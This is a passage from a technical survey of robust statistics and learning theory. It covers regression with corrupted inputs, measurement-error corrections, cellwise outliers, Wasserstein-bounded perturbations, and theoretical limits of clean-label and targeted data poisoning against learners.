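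*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes two earlier algorithms for Gaussian inputs of unknown covariance. The first has an error of order sigma · eta · ln(1/eta) but needs about d²/eta² examples. The second needs only about d/eta examples, but its error is of order sigma · √eta · kappa, where kappa is a condition number that measures how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. With d = 1,000 weights and eta = 0.01, the first needs about 10 billion examples and the second about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best trade-off between error and number of examples that an efficient algorithm can achieve is still unknown.

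Altered inputs cause no permanent error if the responses follow them. Suppose the adversary replaces a small fraction of the inputs without regard to the noise, and each response is then w·x + z for the new x, as when (5, 5) becomes (50, 50). Pensia and colleagues show that the term in eta then disappears from their bound, because every example still obeys the true relationship. (Random measurement error in every input is a different problem, because each response still follows the original input.)

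### When the informative inputs are rare

Filter-then-Huber treats altered inputs and altered responses as two separate problems. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) take its success as a sign that the two problems may be largely separable, at least when altered inputs can be handled at all. They also give an example in which altered inputs can't be handled.

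Suppose 90 of 100 examples are (0, 0) and the other ten are (1, R), so the slope is R and there is no noise. The adversary changes ten of the (0, 0) examples to (1, -R), so the learner receives 80 copies of (0, 0), ten of (1, R) and ten of (1, -R). The learner would receive the same data if the true slope were -R and the adversary changed ten of the (0, 0) examples to (1, R). Guessing a slope of 0 gives an average squared error of 0.1 · R² on the clean examples, and any other guess is worse for one of the two slopes. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no bound on this error can depend only on eta and the noise.

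Filtering can't help, because the false examples have the same input as the genuine ones. Deleting every example at x = 1 would remove all the evidence about the slope.

The example doesn't depend on altering inputs, however. An adversary who can choose its targets could flip the responses of five of the ten informative examples, leaving five that support R and five that support -R. If each response instead has a 10% chance of corruption, the adversary corrupts about one of the ten, and the majority still reveals the slope. The outcome depends on whether the adversary can concentrate its changes on the few informative examples. The varying-rate model shows the same effect in a milder form.

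The theorem of Pensia and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring a bound on the ratio of an input's average fourth power to the square of its average square. If an input is nonzero with probability q, this ratio is at least 1/q, so the bound rules out very small q. Eta must also be small compared with the smallest q that the bound allows. Separating the two problems therefore works when the information in every direction is spread over many more examples than the adversary can alter.

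Rare inputs also undermine the Huber step, even if all the inputs are clean and the responses the adversary can corrupt are chosen at random. Chen and colleagues prove that fitting a line by minimizing any convex loss, including all three methods in the opening example, can leave a squared error of order eta³ · R · sigma, where R now limits the size of the correct outputs. In an example with R = 100, sigma = 1 and eta = 0.1, nearly all inputs equal 0.01, and about one in a thousand equals -1. The adversary corrupts responses at the common input, which shifts the prediction there by about 0.1 and the slope by about 10. The rare examples now have errors of about 10, but there are too few of them to correct the slope. They contribute about 0.1 to the average squared error, ten times as much as the common ones.

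Their own algorithm works for any fixed inputs of length at most 1, if each response is corrupted independently with probability eta. It alternates between fitting weighted least squares and lowering the weights of examples with large residuals. In every direction, the weights must preserve nearly 1 - eta of the inputs' total squared size. Random corruption leaves about that much untouched, so the genuine examples satisfy this rule. A filter limits how much the remaining inputs can vary, whereas this rule prevents the learner from discarding too much of a rare direction. In the example with ten informative inputs and one false response, the learner has to keep about nine of the ten, and the nine whose responses agree give the smallest residuals.

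This algorithm fails when eta is above 1/3 because it can get stuck on a line that fits the corrupted responses. For rates between 1/3 and 1/2, Chen and colleagues use a slower method based on sum-of-squares programming, which replaces a hard search with a larger convex problem. With either method, the typical prediction error on the given inputs approaches a level of order sigma · eta · √ln(1/eta) that does not depend on R as n grows.

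### Guarantees by type of alteration

The table leaves out constants and the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. Inputs are Gaussian with known covariance unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Alteration | Can the error vanish? | Tolerable corruption rate | Efficient method and remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise term replaced, independently of the input | Yes | Any rate below 1, if n is above about d/alpha² | Huber regression, none |
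| Response replaced, independently of the input | Yes | A small constant | Median regression, sigma · eta |
| Response depends on the input, same rate everywhere | Yes, very slowly | A small constant | Median regression, sigma · eta |
| Response altered at a rate that varies with the input | No | A small constant | Huber regression, sigma · eta, up to a logarithm of d |
| Response altered, input replaced with bounded density | No | A small constant | Filter, then Huber, sigma · eta · √ln(1/eta) |
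| Input and response replaced at will | No | A small constant | Filter, then Huber, sigma · eta · √ln(1/eta) |
| The same, covariance unknown | No | A small constant | Filter, then Huber, sigma · √eta; or sigma · eta · ln(1/eta) with about d²/eta² examples |
| Responses altered at random positions, any bounded inputs | No | Any rate below 1/2 | Reweighted least squares or sum-of-squares, sigma · eta · √ln(1/eta) |
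| Input and response replaced, informative inputs as rare as eta | No | None | None possible |

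## Distortions spread over every example

The filters and weighting schemes described so far need most examples to be intact. If an instrument is slightly off on every reading, or an adversary damages one coordinate of nearly every input, there is no majority of clean examples to keep. Some guarantees survive, but they depend on other information, such as the distribution of the errors, the relationships between the coordinates of a clean input, or a limit on how far the inputs have moved.

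### Random error in the inputs

Suppose the true relationship is y = wx + z, where x has mean zero and z is independent noise. The learner sees x' = x + e, where the error e has mean zero and is independent of x and z. With plenty of data, least squares returns the average of x'y divided by the average of x'². Since e is unrelated to y, the first average is w · Var x, just as it would be on clean data. The second is Var x + Var e, so the fitted slope is

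w · Var x / (Var x + Var e).

If Var x is 4 and Var e is 1, a true slope of 1 comes out as 0.8, and more data doesn't help. Statisticians call this attenuation. With several inputs, an error in one of them can also push the weights of the others up or down.

Some input errors do no such harm. Suppose a baker sets an oven to x' degrees and the real temperature is x = x' + e, with e independent of the setting. Then

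y = wx' + (we + z),

and the error only adds noise to the response, so least squares still finds w. This is Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. A noisy thermometer has an error that is independent of the true temperature, whereas the oven's error is independent of the recorded one. If everything is Gaussian, the recorded pairs can look exactly the same in both cases, so the learner has to know how the data came about.

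Errors can also multiply the input. Let x' = ux, where u has mean 1 and is independent of x and z. The average of x'y is again w · Var x, because u averages to 1. The average of x'² is the average of u² times Var x, which is (1 + Var u) · Var x. The slope therefore shrinks by a factor of

1 / (1 + Var u).

If u is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its variance is 0.25 and the factor is again 0.8.

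### Correcting the covariances

Least squares uses the data only through two sets of averages, the covariances of the inputs with each other and their covariances with the response. *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data* (Loh and Wainwright, 2011) replaces both with unbiased estimates of the values they would have with clean inputs. The table gives the corrections for inputs with mean zero.

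| Distortion | Uncorrected slope with one input, relative to w | Correction to the covariances between inputs | Correction to the covariances with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive error e | Var x / (Var x + Var e) | Subtract the covariances of e | None |
| Multiplication by u, with mean 1 | 1 / (1 + Var u) | Divide entry (i, j) by the average of uᵢuⱼ | None |
| Entries missing at random with probability rho, gaps filled with 0 | 1 | Divide variances by 1 - rho and the other entries by (1 - rho)² | Divide by 1 - rho |

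Missing entries cause bias when two inputs are correlated, although they look harmless in the table. Suppose both inputs have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, the true weights are 1 and 0, and a fifth of the entries are missing. Least squares on the filled-in data gives weights of about 0.95 and 0.12, because the second input stands in for the first when the first is missing. The gaps lower the variances from 1 to 0.8, but they lower the covariance between the inputs from 0.5 to 0.32, because a pair contributes only when both entries are present. Dividing the variances and the inputs' covariances with the label by 0.8, and the covariance between the inputs by 0.64, recovers the true weights.

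Loh and Wainwright mainly study problems with more weights than examples, where only k of the d true weights are nonzero. With 500 weights, 100 examples and independent errors of variance 0.04 in every input, subtracting the error covariances leaves a matrix with 400 negative eigenvalues, so the corrected loss falls without limit as the weights grow in those 400 directions. Loh and Wainwright therefore cap the total size of the weights and add a penalty on it. They prove that a simple form of gradient descent still gets about as close to the true weights as the best solution would. In their simulations, ten random starting points all led to the same answer.

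The error in the weights is of order √(k · ln d/n), the same rate as for clean inputs, so it approaches zero as the number of examples grows, even though every input is wrong. But the input errors raise the constant in the bound. If the inputs and the response noise both have standard deviation 1, adding input errors of the same size raises the constant from 1 to about 2.8, so reaching the same bound takes eight times as many examples.

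All of this depends on knowing the distribution of the errors, or at least their averages and covariances. Suppose the recorded input has variance 5, the response has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. If everything is Gaussian, these three numbers are all that can be learned from the data. They are equally consistent with a slope of 1 and an input error of variance 1, or a slope of 0.8 and no input error. A learner who guesses an error variance of 2 when it is 1 will overcorrect and report a slope of 1.33.

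One remedy is to measure some inputs twice. The true value cancels out of the difference between two readings, so half the average squared difference estimates the error variance. Loh and Wainwright prove that their guarantee still holds when the learner estimates the error covariances from separate observations of the noise, and say that repeated measurements work too. This method is better suited to errors from a laboratory instrument than to those from an adversary, who has no reason to alter both readings in the same way.

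No single correction is best, even when the error distribution is known. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, 2026) compared corrected versions of four penalized regression methods in simulations and on genetic data, and found that the right choice depended on the problem.

### Yes-or-no inputs with unknown error rates

A similar problem arises in classification when yes-or-no attributes flip at random but the labels stay correct. Goldman and Sloane (1992) study this case in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the requirement that a learner reach a small error with high probability.) If every attribute flips with the same probability, their algorithm learns rules that join attributes with "and" at any rate below one half, without knowing the rate. If each attribute has its own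 unknown rate, no algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of noise.

Two attributes are enough to show why. Suppose each is "yes" half of the time, they disagree on 10% of clean inputs, and the label equals one of them. If the label equals the first attribute, and only that attribute is noisy, at a rate of 10%, then each recorded attribute disagrees with the label 10% of the time, independently of the other. The same holds if the label equals the second attribute and only the second is noisy. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, and because the two rules disagree on 10% of clean inputs, its error is at least 5% in one of the cases. In general, no learner can guarantee an error of at most epsilon when the attributes have separate, unknown noise rates above 2 · epsilon.

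The learner can tell the two attributes apart if both flip at the same rate. At a 10% rate, the attribute that determines the label disagrees with it on 10% of the examples and the other disagrees on 18%, so the learner can choose the one that agrees more often. If the rates differ, knowing each one also helps, and efficient algorithms exist for that case.

Purely random noise in the inputs can be nearly as harmful as malicious noise, where an adversary rewrites whole examples. Much less is known about an adversary who chooses which input values to flip. *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (Sloan, 1992) withdrew a claimed efficient algorithm for learning rules that join several small "and" conditions with "or" under this kind of noise. It left open whether such an algorithm exists.

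### A few bad entries in almost every row

The inputs form a table with one row per example and d columns. If each entry has a 1% chance of being replaced with an arbitrary value, independently of the others, a row is fully clean with probability 0.99ᵈ, which is 37% for 100 columns and 5% for 300. If the same number of bad entries filled whole rows, 99% of the rows would be clean.

Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*, show what this does to the standard robust estimators of a mean. These estimators look for a majority of rows that fit together, and at a 1% rate the clean rows lose their majority at 69 columns. They are also affine equivariant, meaning that if someone mixes the columns by an invertible linear map, the estimate changes by the same map. Mixing spreads one bad entry over its whole row. Since an equivariant estimator has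 to treat the mixed and unmixed tables alike, it can't take advantage of the fact that most entries in the unmixed table are fine. For many well-known estimators of this kind, the smallest rate of bad entries that can carry the estimate arbitrarily far away is at most

1 - (1/2)^(1/d),

or 50% for one column, 6.7% for ten and 0.7% for a hundred.

In one simulation, Alqallaf and colleagues added a constant to 15% of the entries in each of 15 columns, which left more than 90% of the rows with at least one altered entry. As they raised the constant, the errors of two standard robust estimators grew without limit, and a third estimator crashed. The median of each column, taken separately, was barely affected.

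Column medians, by contrast, are vulnerable to outlying rows. If 10% of the rows are outliers that are large in every column, each median moves by about 0.14 standard deviations. That is small for one column, but over 100 columns the shifts combine to a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 standard deviations.

An adversary who chooses which entries to change can defeat a broader class of estimators with a similar number of bad entries. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) describes an attack on every estimator of the mean that rotates with the data. In a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, the adversary changes one entry in each row, using a different column each time, so that every row adds up to a million. Only 1% of each column has changed, but after a rotation that makes the row total into a coordinate, every row is wrong in that coordinate, and so is the estimate.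 Such estimators therefore break down when about 1/d of each column is bad, where d is the number of columns.

A covariance matrix describes how columns vary together, so medians of single columns can't replace it. Hubert and colleagues review methods that use those relationships to find bad entries. In a dataset of cars, an acceleration time of zero seconds is visibly wrong. The recorded width of a Fiat 500 Abarth isn't unusual for a car, but it is too small for one with that top speed and acceleration. The Detect Deviating Cells algorithm flags this width by predicting each entry from the other columns.

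A newer method, cellMCD, estimates the mean and covariance matrix while choosing which entries to trust. It treats the other entries as missing and penalizes each one to avoid discarding too many. It must also keep a minimum share of the entries in every column, 75% by default. Depending on that minimum, its estimate can stay bounded until about half the entries in a column are bad.

### Repairing entries from the other columns

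Relationships between columns can expose a bad entry and sometimes show how to correct it. Suppose the third column is always the sum of the first two. If a row reads (2, missing, 5), the missing entry must be 3. If it reads (2, 3, 9), at least one entry is false, but the row could have been (2, 3, 5), (2, 7, 9) or (6, 3, 9). A fourth column that holds the first minus the second identifies the original row if only one entry is false. In (2, 3, 9, -1), changing the 9 to 5 is the only single change that makes the row consistent.

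*On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2020) turns this into exact rates. The adversary sees the data and may alter a fraction eta of all entries (not of examples, as elsewhere). It can concentrate its changes in one column, so with 100 columns and eta = 0.001 it can alter 10% of that column. With eta = 0.01 it can alter the entire column, and the column's mean is lost. For Gaussian data without redundancy, the best possible error in the mean is of order eta · d, where d is the number of columns and the error is in standard deviations of the clean data.

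If the clean rows obey exact linear relationships, the best error falls to order

eta · d/m,

where m is the smallest number of entries whose loss can make a row impossible to reconstruct. In the three-column example m is 2, and the fourth column raises it to 3. If five hidden factors generate 100 columns, m is almost always 96, so the error is about 1.04 · eta instead of 100 · eta. An estimator that ignores the relationships can't get this benefit, so the learner has to repair the rows before it estimates anything.

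Missing entries are easy to repair when the relationships are known, because the learner only has to solve a linear system for each row. False entries are much harder to repair because the learner must also identify them, which is NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues repeatedly solve for the row from a few randomly chosen entries and keep the solution that contradicts the fewest other entries. With r hidden factors, this method multiplies their error bound by about r/ln r.

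If the relationships are unknown, the learner has to infer them from the damaged table. Inferring them is impossible if an adversary can hide a whole column, but it can work if the damage to each column is limited. Liu and colleagues tested this on five real datasets, hiding the smallest values in every column to bias the averages. On three datasets, filling the gaps before averaging always beat column means and medians. On the other two, it cut the error by up to half when few values were missing, but the error became high when many were missing. Dropping every incomplete row did worse than ignoring the gaps.

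Hiding values is also a weaker attack than falsifying them. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) considers an adversary who can hide data in a fraction eta of the examples, depending on the values, but can't invent any. For a fixed eta, the best possible error in estimating a Gaussian mean then tends to zero as the number of examples per coordinate, n/d, grows, whereas it wouldn't if the adversary could replace those examples. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ln(n/d), so halving it can require going from 100 examples per coordinate to 100 million.

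### Small movements of every example

Counting altered entries doesn't help when all of them are slightly off. A better measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points have to move to turn one dataset into another. For example, {0, 10} becomes {1, 12} if 0 moves to 1 and 10 to 12, an average of 1.5, or if 0 moves to 12 and 10 to 1, an average of 10.5. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 1.5. (A second version, W2, uses the root mean square instead of the average and gives 1.58 here.) The corruption rate is 100%, because both points changed. Turning {0, 10} into {0, 1,000,000} changes only half of the points, but the Wasserstein distance is nearly 500,000.

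If an adversary can move the points by an average of at most rho, the ordinary mean is off by at most rho. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because the adversary could shift every point by rho in the same direction.

The median, which resists outliers well, does worse. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian and rho is 0.01. The adversary can move the median by about 0.22 by pushing only the points just above it a little higher. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) relates this to the shape of the loss. Resisting outliers requires a loss whose slope is bounded, while resisting small movements of all the points requires a slope that doesn't change abruptly. Squared error meets only the second condition, and absolute error, which yields the median, meets only the first. The Huber loss meets both, and with gamma = 1 it limits the shift in this example to about 0.015.

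### Movement and replacement together

Real data may have both a small bias in every measurement and a few entirely false records. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) models both by letting the adversary replace a fraction eta of the points and move the others by an average of at most rho.

The combination is harder to handle than either corruption alone. The replaced points make the mean fail, and the filters that would remove them rely on the remaining points having limited variance. A small average movement doesn't guarantee that. With 10,000 points and rho = 0.1, the adversary can use its whole budget to move one point by 1,000, which adds 100 to the variance in that direction.

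The solution is to count the points that moved furthest as replaced. If the average movement is 0.1, at most 1% of the points can have moved by more than 10. The points that moved by 10 or less add at most 0.1 · 10 = 1 to the average squared movement, which a filter can tolerate.

Nietert and colleagues estimate the whole distribution and not just its mean. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance between the estimate and the truth after projecting both onto the worst choice of k dimensions, so k = 1 is roughly as hard as estimating the mean and k = d covers the full distribution. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, their error is of order

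√(k · eta) + rho + a sampling error.

No method can improve the first two terms by more than a constant factor. With eta = 0.01, the first term is 0.1 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 100. The sampling error is the bigger obstacle in high dimensions. For k above 2, this error shrinks like n^(-1/k), so halving it at k = 10 takes about a thousand times as much data.

Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its constants were chosen for the proof rather than for practical use. With eta = 0.01, the filter as written removes nothing until the excess variance reaches at least 100 million.

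For Gaussian data, the first term could in principle fall to √k · eta · √ln(1/eta), and Nietert and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve this even for the mean. They suspected that it might be computationally hard. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, showed that it isn't. A large family of existing filters already reaches an error of order

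eta · √ln(1/eta) + rho + √(d/n)

once the user raises a single parameter to allow for rho. The moved dataset may have a huge variance, but they prove that it always contains a large subset whose mean and variance are well behaved, and these filters need no more than that.

Pittas and Pensia also allow a stronger adversary. Their budget limits the average movement in each direction separately, not the average length of the movement. Suppose every point in 100 dimensions receives independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. The points move a distance of about 1, but only 0.08 on average in any one direction. Rho would therefore have to be 1 under the older guarantee but can be 0.08 under the newer one.

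Later papers apply these budgets to other tasks, sometimes with larger error. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) applies the combined adversary to learning a map that turns one distribution into another, and the error grows with √rho, which is 0.1 when rho is 0.01. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) estimates a probability density after bounded movements of the whole sample.

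*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) bounds how much the squared error on clean data exceeds that of the best linear rule. If the adversary moves the sample by a W2 distance of at most rho, and the sample is large enough, the excess is of order kappa · rho², where kappa is at least 1 and depends on the clean distribution.

An adversary with this budget can do much more damage than random error of the same size. Take one input with variance 1 and let rho be 0.1. Random errors shrink the slope by 1%, for an excess squared error of about 0.0001 · w². If the adversary instead multiplies every input by 1.1, the slope shrinks by 9% and the excess is about 0.008 · w². The learner can't undo this, because the adversary could have multiplied by 0.9 within the same budget and biased the slope the other way. Loh and Wainwright's correction removes the error as the sample grows,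 but only if the learner knows the distribution of the distortion. If the learner knows only a bound on the distance, some error remains however much data there is.

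## Adding, replacing or removing examples while every label stays correct

An adversary can mislead a learner using only genuine, correctly labeled examples, by choosing which ones the learner sees. Most guarantees assume that the training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs, and this selection can break that assumption. The classification results here assume that some function in the learner's class, the target, labels every input correctly.

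### Insertions that look like help

*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) defines a monotone adversary that knows the target and the clean distribution. The adversary sees n clean examples and inserts m more inputs of its choice, all with correct labels. The learner receives all n + m examples in random order and is evaluated by its error on fresh inputs from the clean distribution.

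Empirical risk minimization is safe against this adversary, however large m is. A function that fits all n + m examples also fits the n clean ones. By uniform convergence, it is likely that every function in the class that fits the clean examples has an error of at most order

d · ln(n/d)/n,

where d is the VC dimension. The word "every" matters, because it covers whichever function the insertions steer the learner towards.

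Without corruption, the best possible expected error is of order d/n. The extra logarithmic factor is about 11.5 for a million examples and d = 10. Several more elaborate algorithms avoid this factor on clean data, but Larsen and colleagues show that a monotone adversary can make all the known ones lose this advantage.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm is the worst affected. To classify a test input, it lists every way functions in the class can label the training inputs and the test input together. It connects labellings that differ on exactly one input, and directs the connections to minimize the maximum number leading away from any one labelling. If two labellings match the training labels, they differ only on the test input, and the algorithm picks the one that their connection points to.

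Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs, each with a partner that never occurs in clean data. The target function labels everything -1. For each input, the class also contains a function that labels that input and its partner +1 and everything else -1. A clean sample of 1,000 examples contains about 787 different inputs, so a test input is missing from the sample about 61% of the time.

On clean data, the all-negative labelling has about 788 connections, one for each sample input and one for the test input, and at most one of them may point away from it. If the algorithm chooses at random among the permitted arrangements, it misclassifies a new input with probability about 1/789, and its overall error is below 0.1%.

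Now the adversary inserts the partner of every input in the sample, correctly labelled -1. The functions for those inputs then differ from the target on two training inputs instead of one, so their connections disappear. Only the connection for the test input is left, and it is equally likely to point either way, so the error rises to about 30%. Empirical risk minimization has an error of at most 0.05% in both cases, because any function that fits the data disagrees with the target on at most one of the 2,000 inputs.

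The algorithm's guarantee relies on the test input and the n clean training inputs being n + 1 interchangeable draws, of which the algorithm would get at most d wrong if each were used as the test input. The inserted partners reveal which draws were in the training set, so the test input can be told apart from the rest. If the adversary must choose its insertions before seeing the sample, the draws stay interchangeable and the expected error is at most d/(n + 1), however many insertions it makes.

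The other optimal algorithms train on several large subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Voting helps because functions trained on different subsets rarely make the same mistakes. In Larsen and colleagues' construction, the adversary finds d inputs missing from the sample and inserts a few copies of a special input that identifies them. Most subsets contain a copy, and the function trained on each such subset is wrong on exactly those d inputs. This restores the logarithmic factor in the error, and the number of insertions needed doesn't grow with n. The base learner in this construction is contrived, but a second construction gets the same result with a base learner that picks at random among the functions that fit its training data.

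These are failures of particular algorithms. A majority vote over the whole class makes no mistakes in any of the constructions, and it is still open whether some learner can always reach d/n. The extra logarithmic factor is also fairly small. The one-inclusion graph result is more worrying for some problems with many possible labels, where that algorithm is the only known way to drive the error to zero even on clean data.

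### Insertions aimed at one test input

The monotone adversary doesn't know the test input. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an adversary who does, as in the clean-label attacks researchers have run against image networks. They measure the attackable rate, the share of test inputs on which such an adversary could cause a mistake by inserting correctly labelled examples.

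A low average error doesn't guarantee a low attackable rate. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the class consists of functions that label one interval positive, and the target labels everything negative. One learner that fits the data labels positive the longest interval containing no training input. For almost any test input, the adversary can insert negative examples everywhere else until the gap around that input is the longest. The attackable rate is 100%, although each attacked model is wrong only on one short interval. A learner that picks the shortest interval fitting the data has an attackable rate of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

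For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no choice of learner protects against correctly labelled additions. In three dimensions, Blum and colleagues place the inputs on a sphere and use a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle as the boundary. All the clean inputs lie on this circle and are positive, while inputs on the side of the plane that contains the sphere's centre are negative. The adversary takes a test input on the circle, draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only there, and inserts equally many examples from it, correctly labelled negative. The training data then contain a positive and a negative circle that touch at the test input. By symmetry, either could be the clean one, so the learner's prediction is wrong half of the time, however much clean data it has.

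The construction requires inputs on the boundary. If a margin separates the inputs from the boundary, linear classifiers become learnable in this sense, but the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the dimension. A support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin, can require that many even if the adversary inserts only one example. In high dimensions, nearly all the positive training inputs are far from any given test input, so a single negative example nearby can determine the prediction. With 3,000 coordinates, the proved lower bound on the number of examples for an attackable rate of 1% is nearly two billion.

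If the adversary can insert at most t examples, d · t/epsilon clean ones are enough for an attackable rate of epsilon, up to logarithmic factors. The learner splits the data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains on each and takes a majority vote. With t = 10 there are 101 blocks, and a wrong prediction needs at least 51 wrong votes. At most ten of those can come from blocks with inserted examples, so at least 41 clean blocks must be wrong about that input. The attackable rate is therefore at most about 2.5 times the average error of a function trained on one clean block. This argument doesn't depend on the labels of the inserted examples, so it also covers false labels. Blum and colleagues conclude that correct labels don't make the worst case fundamentally easier for a given VC dimension.

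### Replacing a random fraction

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) studies p-tampering, a form of malicious noise at rate p in which every replacement must be correctly labelled.

A learner can still achieve low average error under this corruption for any p below 1, because the untouched examples are a random sample, the target fits all the data, and collecting more data makes up for the lost examples. If the adversary could use false labels, p = 1/2 would be enough to make the data useless, because the adversary could make every label as likely to be wrong as right.

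An adversary with one test input in mind gains a little. If the learner would misclassify that input with probability q over the random draw of the training set, p-tampering can raise the probability to about

q/(1 - p + pq).

For q = 0.1 and p = 0.1, that is an increase from 10% to 11%.

An adversary that sees the examples before deciding which ones to replace can hide the evidence that separates two targets. In the toy problem with inputs from 1 to 10, it can replace every 6 with a 1, which takes a budget of roughly 10%. The learner then can't tell a cut at 5.5 from a cut at 6.5, whatever the sample size. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the same idea to prove that learning can fail without any wrong labels.

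### Why √m replacements can be enough

Choosing what to replace is far more powerful when the adversary also knows the test input. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider a deterministic learner trained on m independent examples. Suppose it would misclassify a given test input with probability q over the draw of the training set. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise this probability to at least 1 - gamma by replacing at most

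√(m · ln(1/(q · gamma)))

examples with other correctly labelled ones. For a million examples and q = gamma = 0.01, that is 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the data, to turn a 1% chance of a mistake into a 99% chance.

The reason is concentration of measure, a general property of independent draws that has little to do with learning. Suppose a million fair coins are tossed and the outcome is bad if there are at least 501,163 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. About 99% of outcomes have at least 498,837 heads, so changing 2,326 tails to heads is nearly always enough to make the outcome bad. More generally, for any set of outcomes of independent draws with probability q, all but a fraction gamma of outcomes are within the stated number of changes of the set. Here each outcome is a training set, and it is bad if the learner trained on it gets the test input wrong. Bad training sets still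 have correct labels, so the adversary can change the original training set into a nearby bad one.

The theorem assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the data, the learner and the target. It also covers any other bad event that the training set determines, including a high overall error. This seems to conflict with the finding that replacing a small fraction of the examples can raise average error only slightly.

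The results are consistent because the budget depends on q. For a class of fixed VC dimension, the probability that the error of empirical risk minimization exceeds a fixed level falls exponentially with m. If that probability is e^(-0.01m), the formula gives a budget of at least 0.1 · m, a constant fraction of the data. A budget of order √m can push the average error only past levels that the learner already had a fair chance of exceeding.

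The same is true of single test inputs. In the toy problem, a learner trained on 1,000 examples can misclassify 6 only if the sample contains no 6, which happens by chance with probability about 10⁻⁴⁶. To remove every 6, the adversary has to replace roughly 100 examples, rather than about 32 (√1,000).

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, point out that the amplification results don't establish what fraction of test inputs is vulnerable. They prove that the best learner can keep this fraction to order d · eta, even if the adversary tailors its changes to each test input and can use false labels. For d = 10 and 3,035 replacements in a million, d · eta is about 3%. So an adversary may be nearly certain to succeed on some inputs but unable to succeed on most.

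That result requires a function in the class that fits the clean data perfectly. If even the best function has some error, an adversary can in some cases force any deterministic learner to have at least twice that error. Learners whose random choices stay hidden from the adversary can do better. According to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, their best achievable excess error is of order √(d · eta), or about 17% in the same example.

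### Deleting the most informative values

If nine people earn 30,000 a year and a tenth earns 1,030,000, the mean income is 130,000. An adversary who deletes the highest income lowers the mean to 30,000, even though every remaining record is true. Deleting a random record would usually change the mean little. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) uses this difference between chosen and random deletion to explain why an adversary who inspects the values before discarding some is more harmful than one who only inserts values and discards at random.

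Still, deleting a fraction eta of a distribution shifts its mean by at most √(eta/(1 - eta)) standard deviations, which is a third of a standard deviation for eta = 0.1. The income example reaches this limit. For a Gaussian, deleting the top 10% lowers the mean by about 0.20 standard deviations and the median by 0.13. But inserting a single value can move the mean any distance.

Distribution learning reverses this order. The learner receives an unlabeled sample from an unknown member of a known class of distributions and has to estimate the whole distribution. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the estimate and the true distribution assign to any event. A learner is robust if its error stays below a constant times eta, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

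Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, prove that every learnable class is robustly learnable under oblivious insertion, with error at most about 2 eta. Their method runs an ordinary learner on every subset of a suitable size. At least one subset contains only clean examples, which are still a random sample, so its estimate is good. A standard selection procedure then compares all the estimates with the data and picks one that is nearly as good. The method is too slow to be practical, since even 20 examples have 184,756 subsets of size 10.

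Deleting examples can make a learnable problem unlearnable. In a typical distribution from Ben-David and colleagues' counterexample, 90% of the draws are a fixed value, 9.9% are random members of an unknown finite set of numbers, and 0.1% are a tag that identifies the set. The learner can identify the set as soon as it sees a tag, and 5,000 draws contain at least one with a probability above 99%. An adversary with a budget of 0.1% can remove all the tags. The learner then has to work out the set from its members, and because the set can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size brings the error below about 1.2%.

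That is 12 times eta, which a large enough constant could cover. But the class also contains distributions in which the set has a total probability of about 1% and the tag has a probability of one in a million. For these, the unavoidable error is more than 1,000 times eta, and the ratio keeps growing along the sequence, so no constant covers the whole class. The class is still learnable from clean data, because whenever the tag is too rare to find, nearly all the draws are the fixed value, and guessing that value alone is accurate enough.

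In classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, whether or not the class contains a perfect classifier. Deletion is also tractable when there are only two candidate distributions. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives exact formulas for the pair of censored distributions that is hardest to tell apart.

### Decoy tags from an adaptive adversary

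The positive result for insertion requires an oblivious adversary. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that an adversary who sees the sample first can defeat every learner for the same class by insertion alone.

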